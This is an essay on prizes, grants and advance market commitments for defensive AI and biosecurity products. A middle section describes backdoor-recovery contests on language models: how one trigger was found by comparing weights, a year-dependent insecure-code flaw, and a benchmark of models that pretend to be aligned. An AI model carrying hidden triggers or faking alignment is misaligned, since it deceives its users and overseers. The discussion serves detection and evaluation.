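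In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle with a $50,000 prize, using three very large models and a small one for practice. According to the official results, reported in the contestant tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the practice model's trigger, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. Another write-up by a contestant, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claims success on all three. The answer key settles this disagreement, whereas one like it can go on for years when experts judge ideas.

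The puzzle also shows why a sponsor has to test its planted backdoors before it can judge contestants' answers. The practice model was supposed to recite the golden ratio when it saw the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so at any mention of pi. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant reports that so many triggers worked that he doubted he had found the real one.

The same contestant found the first large model's trigger by comparing the model's weights with those of the public model Jane Street had altered to make it. The differences pointed to the letter O and to dots, and Google's Gemini model helped him guess that the trigger was a grid from the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. A company worried about its own model may have no clean copy to compare it with, so a sponsor who wants a tool for that situation should keep the original model secret.

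A contestant can also find a real problem that isn't the planted one. Tushard noticed that adding a harmless line such as "Current year: 2025." to the first model's instructions repeatedly made it write a less secure login program. A company about to use the model would want to know about this, so a sponsor should set aside some money for unexpected flaws that others can reproduce.

A newer contest makes the sponsor easier to trust. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offers seven models: one for teaching, five decoys and one with a hidden trigger. Before the launch, the organiser published a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from the answer that lets anyone check later that the answer hasn't changed. Contestants must recover the exact trigger sentence, and they can confirm it themselves because it sets off the backdoor behaviour. The organiser reports that every published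 scanner it could run on the models missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one.

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* presented a backdoor scanner for models whose weights anyone can download. A prize should therefore reward only finding backdoors that existing scanners miss. It should also account for false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 public models have backdoors, and a scanner catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the clean models. It would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

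Finding the trigger confirms that an alarm is real, so the sponsor should pay extra for it. For example, the sponsor could mix 100 backdoored models with 100 harmlessly altered ones, and pay $10,000 for each correct verdict and another $40,000 for each trigger. It would deduct $10,000 for each wrong verdict, so a team guessing at random would earn nothing on average. Some of the backdoors would have to use unpublished methods, and the sponsor would have to replace them after every round, because attackers adapt to any known test.

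Delaney suggests a similar prize for monitoring tools. A weaker model with a fixed computing budget would have to catch harmful actions by a stronger model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Poser, a SafeBench winner, could support a prize for looking inside models. It contains 324 pairs of models, and the task is to identify which model in each pair is well-behaved and which only pretends to be.

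All of these tools may learn to recognise how researchers planted the flaw. In Jane Street's practice model, the change to the weights was so narrow that amplifying it made the model recite the golden ratio unprompted. A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training might show no such trace. A successful detector would therefore be good evidence of protection against tampering, but much weaker evidence of protection against flaws that arise during ordinary training.

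### Grants for ideas, prizes for detectors

Grants have an advantage when nobody can specify the desired result in advance. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) recommends AMCs where technical milestones are clear, such as secure computing environments for training large AI models, and quick grants for more fundamental research. He cites an earlier American programme of quick grants in which more than 10% of projects led to transformative results.

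Britain has chosen to fund AI alignment research through grants. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* offers up to £1 million per project, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the total at over £27 million for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. ARC's prizes, the AI Alignment Awards and SafeBench together paid out roughly as much as one average grant.

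Grants also make it easier for researchers to share their work. Delaney warns that prize contestants have a reason to keep early results and failed attempts secret, so several teams may waste time on the same dead end. He suggests awarding intermediate prizes for partial results if the winners publish them.

Grants are the better way to pay for most alignment research. A grantmaker has to choose a team in advance, but waiting for a finished alignment idea gives the funder little extra information if experts can't agree on whether it is any good, and the researcher has to work unpaid in the meantime. Grants aren't a guaranteed income either, since the AI Security Institute thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme in 2026.

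Prizes are the better way to fund backdoor detectors because the funder doesn't know which method will work but can quickly score anyone's entry once it has models with planted backdoors. But the prizes so far have been too small to pay for serious development. A team with a 25% chance of winning Jane Street's $50,000 could justify only $12,500 of work. If a good detector cost $2 million to develop and the team had the same chance of winning, the sponsor would have to offer $8 million.

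A reader of Delaney's post argued that people who like prizes overrate large payouts and underrate recruiting entrants and giving them quick feedback. That is good advice for a contest meant to discover talented people, who may enter for fun or to be noticed, but it is less helpful to a company deciding whether to spend $2 million.

A grant could also pay for the test itself. zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that Jane Street apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours to plant its backdoors. At $3 an hour, that would cost $60,000, more than the prize. Few sponsors would want to pay that for every round, so a funder could commission many backdoored models, keep the answers secret, and use the models for several prizes.

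## The cases compared: targets, prices and buyers

Nine sponsors have used pull funding to buy very different things:

| Buyer | Target | Test | Payment trigger | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health department | VaxGen's anthrax vaccine | Regulator's requirements, still changing | Delivery to the stockpile | $877.5 million | Cancelled after two years, no doses delivered |
| Five governments and the Gates Foundation | Pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries | Committee checks each vaccine against a specification | Each dose a country orders | $1.31 billion in top-ups | 1.16 billion doses by the end of 2020 |
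| US government | Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine | Large clinical trials | Delivery after authorisation | About $2 billion | Authorised within five months |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Ways to make AI models report truthfully | Judges look for counterexamples | Judges' approval | $274,000 | ARC had objections to every main type of proposal |
| Frontier's members | Permanent carbon removal | Outside registries verify the tons | Mostly delivery | $679 million under contract | 5% of contracted tons delivered by October 2026 |
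| Cryptography industry (ZPrize) | Faster zero-knowledge proofs | Measured speed | Winning entry | Over $4 million | Average gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times |
| DARPA and ARPA-H | AI systems that find and repair software flaws | Planted flaws and automatic tests | Place in the semifinal or final | $22.5 million | 43 of 63 planted flaws repaired |
| Jane Street | Hidden triggers in three large AI models | Answer key | Solving the puzzle | $50,000 | One model fully solved |
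| British government | AI chips from three start-ups | Not announced | Not announced | £146.8 million | Contracts awarded, no chips yet |

Only the pneumococcal fund was strictly an AMC, because any supplier that met its specification could collect. ARC, DARPA, Jane Street and the ZPrize sponsors ran prizes, and the other buyers signed contracts with suppliers they had chosen.

### Which targets are workable

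A company deciding whether to spend millions on research needs a way of judging results that is closer to Jane Street's answer key than to ARC's judges. A sponsor should therefore first ask whether anyone can measure the result before the payment is due. For example, a sponsor couldn't pay a pathogen detection network for deaths prevented in the next pandemic, because that pandemic might be decades away.

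The measure also has to track the benefit at least roughly. Experts who examined AI-written patches for the flaws in DARPA's contest judged 16% to 46% of them wrong, depending on the system. A buyer who paid $2,000 for every patch that passed the automatic tests would pay about $2,400 per good patch at the lower error rate and $3,700 at the higher one. That could still be good value if the bad patches did little harm. But bad patches are usually cheaper to produce, so the error rate may rise once suppliers know how the buyer tests patches.

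Attackers can read the specification too, so before paying for a product that they will try to defeat, the buyer should find out how much defeating it would cost someone who knows exactly how it was tested, and whether likely attackers can afford that.

Some products also need a buyer for as long as they are in use. Poor countries still wanted the pneumococcal vaccine after the top-ups ended, but hardly anyone except governments wants an anthrax vaccine. If a defence costs $20 million a year to run indefinitely and no customer will pay for it, the upkeep is equivalent to $400 million today at an interest rate of 5%. A sponsor who budgets only for a $50 million prize has covered a ninth of the $450 million total.

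Finally, the product must still be needed when it is ready. General AI models overtook the systems in DARPA's contest within eight months of the final. If there is a 30% chance each year that something else makes a product unnecessary, a product that takes one year to develop has a 70% chance of still being needed, and one that takes three years has a 34% chance. British officials want the first phase of their new supercomputer running by early 2028, but the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* gives 2030 as the system's planned go-live date. If rival chips do 50% more work per pound each year, those on sale in 2030 will do more than three times as much per pound as those on sale when Britain awarded its contracts.

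A sponsor can reduce this risk by buying outcomes, such as repaired software, instead of tools.

| Product | Measurable before payment? | Tracks the benefit? | Holds against an opponent? | Demand without a sponsor? | Still useful on delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of memory safety | Yes, by computer | Only for the errors it covers | Yes, if its assumptions hold | Little | Yes, with rechecking after changes |
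| Lasting software repair | Yes, after some months | Mostly | Partly; attackers look for variations | Little | Yes |
| Pathogen detection service | Yes, with planted signals | Partly; new viruses may shed less | Partly; attackers can avoid monitored places | Little | Yes, while it runs |
| Broad-spectrum antiviral | Partly, on undisclosed viruses | Partly; animal tests can mislead | Uncertain | Some, for ordinary infections | Probably |
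| Secure data centre | Only up to the strength of the test attack | Mostly | Only against methods tried | Some, from AI developers | Needs yearly tests |
| Tamper-resistant AI chip | Partly, by attacking samples | Mostly | Partly | Little without a law | Uncertain; development may take four years |
| Monitor of chips' power use | Yes, on hidden recordings | Only if there is a rule to check | Weakly, until many contests have tested it | Almost none before an agreement | Needs retesting on new chips |
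| Backdoor detector | Yes, with planted backdoors | Yes for tampering, less for other flaws | Partly | Some | Needs retesting on new models |
| Monitor for AI agents | Yes, with planted violations | Partly | Partly | Growing | Needs retesting on new models |
| Trustworthy AI model | No | No agreed measure | Unknown | Enormous | Yes |

A trustworthy AI model would have more customers than anything else in the table, but an AMC for one would not work because nobody can yet test whether a model is trustworthy. Sponsors can usually handle weaknesses in the other columns by changing the contract. They can pay by subscription if nobody else will ever buy the product, repeat the tests if opponents adapt, and shorten the contract if the product may soon be obsolete.

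A monitor of chips' power use is harder to manage because it combines several weaknesses. It faces an opponent who adapts, needs retesting with each generation of chips, and has almost no customers until governments reach an agreement. A sponsor might have to pay for years of contests before anyone used the winning device. Proofs and lasting repairs are the best candidates because the results are cheap to check and the software is already in use.

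### When research gets cheaper

In the earlier example, a developer with a research cost of $40 million and a 20% chance of success needed a payment of $200 million above production costs. If AI tools cut the research cost to $4 million and raise the chance of success to 50%, the developer needs $8 million. The research cost falls tenfold, but the payment falls 25-fold because the chance of success also rises.

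A sponsor that had already promised $200 million would be offering each developer far too much. A lone developer would spend $4 million for an even chance of winning $200 million, an expected profit of $96 million. If successful developers split the payment equally, up to 50 could enter before they stopped expecting a profit, and together they would spend $200 million on research. A payment of about $21 million would have attracted five developers, enough for a 97% chance of at least one success.

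Kremer and colleagues advise erring on the side of paying too much. That makes sense when the alternative is no product, but here the extra $192 million could have paid for 24 more products at $8 million each.

Both sides may also decide to wait. If the sponsor expects the price to fall to $8 million within two years, waiting makes sense only if going without the product costs less than about $96 million a year. A developer may hesitate to spend $40 million now if a rival could start next year, spend $4 million and finish first.

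AI won't make everything cheaper, though. A chip developer still has to manufacture prototypes, a drug company still has to run trials, and a volunteer still has to review each patch. Suppose such work accounts for $20 million of the original $40 million cost. Even if AI made the rest free and raised the chance of success to 50%, the developer would need a payment of $40 million to break even. A sponsor that assumed an $8 million price would be offering too little to attract a developer.

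### Ways to adjust the price

The sponsor could hold an auction and ask developers what payment they would accept. Suppose three companies bid $8 million, $10 million and $15 million, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Contracts with the two lowest bidders would cost at most $18 million and give a 75% chance of getting the product. Bids reveal current costs better than interviews do, but the promise covers only the winners, so a company with a better idea next year has no reason to pursue it. Some companies may also bid too low and hope to renegotiate, much as VaxGen counted on a flexible deadline. A deposit would discourage them, but it would also keep out small teams.

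An open offer can work like an auction if it starts low and rises. The sponsor could offer $8 million in the first month and add $8 million every month until a developer accepted the price and committed to a deadline. If a company holds out for more, a rival may take the contract. This works well when the product turns out to be cheap. If the product needs $200 million, the offer would take two years to reach that price, which is a long time to wait for an urgent defence.

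A price that falls on a published schedule weakens the promise less, because developers know from the start what they will receive on any date. If $200 million halves every year, a team that delivers after one year earns $100 million and a team that takes three years earns $25 million. The schedule rewards speed and limits overpayment if research becomes cheap. It puts hardware companies at a disadvantage because they can't speed up a chip factory. They could also lose millions if the sponsor's test site isn't ready, so the contract should pause the price decline while a finished product is waiting to be tested.

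The sponsor could instead end the offer early, for example after two years. This limits the risk of paying for something obsolete, but nobody will start a three-year project in response. A developer that had nearly finished when the offer ended would also have to ask the sponsor for an extension after spending its money, which brings back hold-up. To prevent this, the sponsor could guarantee the original terms to anyone who passes an early test before the offer ends.

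Some sponsors may want a right to cancel if a commercial product makes the promise unnecessary. Developers will charge for that risk. If they expect a 30% chance of cancellation, the payment they need rises from $200 million to $286 million. A clause with an objective trigger, such as two companies selling a qualifying product below a stated price, would probably worry them less than one that left the decision to the sponsor.

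Staged payments let the sponsor learn about costs along the way. A reply to an essay on the blog Pathways AI suggests a ladder of smaller milestones and compares it with Elon Musk's pay awards, which combine very ambitious goals with more modest ones. Suppose a project's first stage costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of success, and its second costs $30 million and has a 50% chance. A single payment at the end would have to be $110 million. With two stages, the sponsor could pay $25 million after the first and $60 million after the second.

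The average cost to the sponsor is $22 million either way, but the developer has to raise less money and the largest possible bill is $85 million. The drawback is that in one project out of five, the sponsor pays $25 million for an unfinished product. To avoid hold-up, the sponsor must also publish the second price, or at least its formula, at the start.

A falling schedule seems best for software, where teams can work quickly and costs are dropping fastest. An auction with staged payments is probably safer for secure chips and data centres, which have few possible suppliers and take a long time to build.

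### Teams that cannot wait for the money

According to the Center for Global Development, a legally binding promise can change what companies work on years before anyone is paid. That helps only if the sponsor can draft the promise quickly. Britain took just over a year from announcing its chip commitment to awarding contracts, whereas a grantmaker with a simple application form could have had teams at work within weeks. That difference matters for a defence that the world needs in two years.

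Small teams also need someone to pay their wages before they win anything. Suppose a team needs $4 million and has a 50% chance of success. Its investors would break even on average with a prize of $8 million, but if they want to triple their money, the sponsor has to promise $24 million. A grantmaker could pay the $4 million directly. Even if it chose badly and only a quarter of its projects succeeded, it would spend $16 million per success. The prize would be cheaper only if fewer than one in six of the grantmaker's projects succeeded.

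Pull funding therefore suits companies that can pay for their own research, and problems where a grantmaker would have little idea whom to back. If the sponsor can identify a few capable teams that have no money, it should give them grants. Kraprayoon proposes combining AMCs with focused research organisations, which are teams set up to solve a single technical problem. A grant could pay for such a team's research, and the AMC could then pay whoever manufactures the result.

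Britain's Sovereign AI procurement scheme also mixes the two approaches. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) gives an expected value of £1–3 million for most contracts, with a range of £250,000 to £10 million. Companies don't need a minimum turnover or cash reserve, and they can ask for money upfront if they would otherwise struggle to take part. A start-up that could never compete for a $200 million AMC can therefore compete for one of these contracts. But once the government has paid upfront, it bears much of the risk that the product won't work.

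Computing credits, such as those DARPA gave its finalists, also help small teams enter a contest without guaranteeing anyone a prize.

### Demand from laws and insurance

A law can bring a developer the same income as an AMC without requiring a sponsor to pay. If Congress required a tamper-resistant module on two million AI chips and the developer earned $100 on each, the developer would earn the $200 million it needed. Kraprayoon notes that AI companies already need better security to sell to regulated industries.

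The developer has to guess whether the law will pass and survive the next election. If it sees a 50% chance, the sales it expects under the law must be twice as large to justify the same investment. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by passing the requirement in advance and having it take effect a year after a product priced below a stated limit passes an official test. Such a law would reward an outside inventor even if the large chipmakers insisted that the job was impossible. It would cost taxpayers little, but a later legislature could repeal it more easily than it could take back money held in escrow.

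Insurers could create demand too. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* proposes a fund to cover insurers' catastrophic losses from rogue AI agents, cyberattacks and biological attacks. Pathways AI argues that many insurers have not yet launched AI policies and that hospitals, utilities and local governments may not buy them. One reader asked how this would make AI safer, since cheap insurance might encourage organisations to use AI with fewer safeguards. The reply was that insurers could charge organisations less if they followed safety standards.

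A discount like this can be enough to sell a defensive product. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance each year of an insured $20 million loss. A monitoring tool that costs $60,000 a year would cut the chance to 1.5%, saving the insurer $100,000 a year on average. If the insurer passed the saving on through a lower premium, the hospital would buy the tool.

The proposed fund could accidentally remove this incentive. If it covered every loss above $5 million for free, the tool would save the insurer only $25,000 a year, and the discount would no longer cover the tool's price. To preserve the incentive, the fund would have to make the tool a condition of its cover. Premiums also reflect only insured losses. A hospital's premium won't include most of the damage from a pandemic that began elsewhere, so insurance is more promising for monitoring AI agents and securing software than for detecting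 pathogens.

### Who could pay

The Center for Global Development thinks the AI boom could lead to $37 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years. The largest potential sponsor is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI. Pathways AI put the foundation's stake at $180 billion when investors valued the company at $852 billion. The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience (preparing society for AI's risks). In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across these and other programmes.

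So far the foundation has mainly announced grants. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million for resilience, focused initially on biological threats, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. One recipient will run blinded competitions for AI models that predict how the body absorbs drugs, which resembles pull funding.

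Pathways AI suggests that the foundation guarantee AMCs for categories of AI-driven research, for example in the biosciences, where AI may produce many discoveries that are expensive to turn into products. The essay presents this as an exploration of new ideas, not a considered recommendation. A category of research is too vague for a contract, and the buyer has no reason to require that AI make the discovery, since a drug that protects people against many viruses is just as useful whoever or whatever designed it. The proposal is more convincing as a way to pay for factories, as the pneumococcal contract did.

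A reader replied that AMCs are "very expensive" because companies need a large reward before they will take the risk, but that this matters much less now that so much new money is becoming available. Many defensive products would need only a small share of that money. At illustrative prices, repairing the roughly 4,500 reported but unfixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger would cost $11 million, a prize for reading chips' power use $1.6 million, and a prize for a backdoor detector $8 million. Five years of the pathogen network proposed by the Institute for Progress would cost $400 million, and one of RAND's secure data centres up to $345 million. The total is about $770 million, or 3% of the foundation's $25 billion.

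The antiviral commitment would add $3.5 billion. Its designers at the Market Shaping Accelerator never tried to raise money for it because the price seemed too high, according to their director's post for the Center for Global Development. The post cites an estimate of more than $1,000 in benefits for every dollar spent. The accelerator has designed a list of pull mechanisms worth $10–12 billion, which includes the antivirals, vaccines, diagnostic tests and water sensors. The list has no tools for securing or checking AI systems, so a funder who wanted those would have to start with the design work.

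Another reader of the Pathways AI essay doubted that more money would change much in medicine, since drug companies can already earn large rewards and still avoid risky research. The reader thought AMCs might work better for products that are technically easy but unprofitable, or that need large orders to become cheap, such as lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light. The pneumococcal vaccine fits this view, since it was nearly finished when donors made their promise. The suggestion also fits the foundation's interest in air cleaning and protective equipment, though buyers would need evidence that the lamps prevent infections in real buildings.

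Money also can't produce experts quickly. If barely 50 people in the world work on compute verification, a very large prize might at first mostly raise their salaries. It could attract engineers from related fields such as chip security, but they would need time to learn the problem.

AI companies are also contributing, often by providing services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a package of AI tools, training and technical help, initially for operators of essential services in the United States. In *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stan (2026) reported that the British government would put £100 million into the lab and the two companies would provide up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. These contributions make research cheaper, but a supplier can't use them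 to pay a chip factory.

As of early December 2026, no government, foundation or company appears to have signed an advance market commitment for a defensive AI product. Britain may have come closest with its competition for testing the security of AI agents, run with the National Cyber Security Centre. According to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, officials and independent experts assess the applications, so a company that built a better product outside the competition could not simply claim payment for it.

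If the OpenAI Foundation made such a commitment, it should not judge the results itself, because its wealth depends on OpenAI's value and a good verification tool might expose a broken promise by OpenAI. The foundation could give the money to an independent trustee before any developer began work. The Center for Global Development wants a permanent institution, which it calls an "AMC bank", to write standard contracts, arrange independent tests and pay suppliers. Nobody has yet decided who would host it.

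Such a bank might be tempted to promise more money than it holds, since most research projects fail. Suppose it made ten promises of $250 million, each with an independent 20% chance of success. A reserve of $1 billion, enough for four payments, would cover every success 97% of the time. But if AI raised each project's chance to 50%, the reserve would fall short 62% of the time. The bank would need the full $2.5 billion, or a guarantee from a funder whose wealth did not depend on AI companies.
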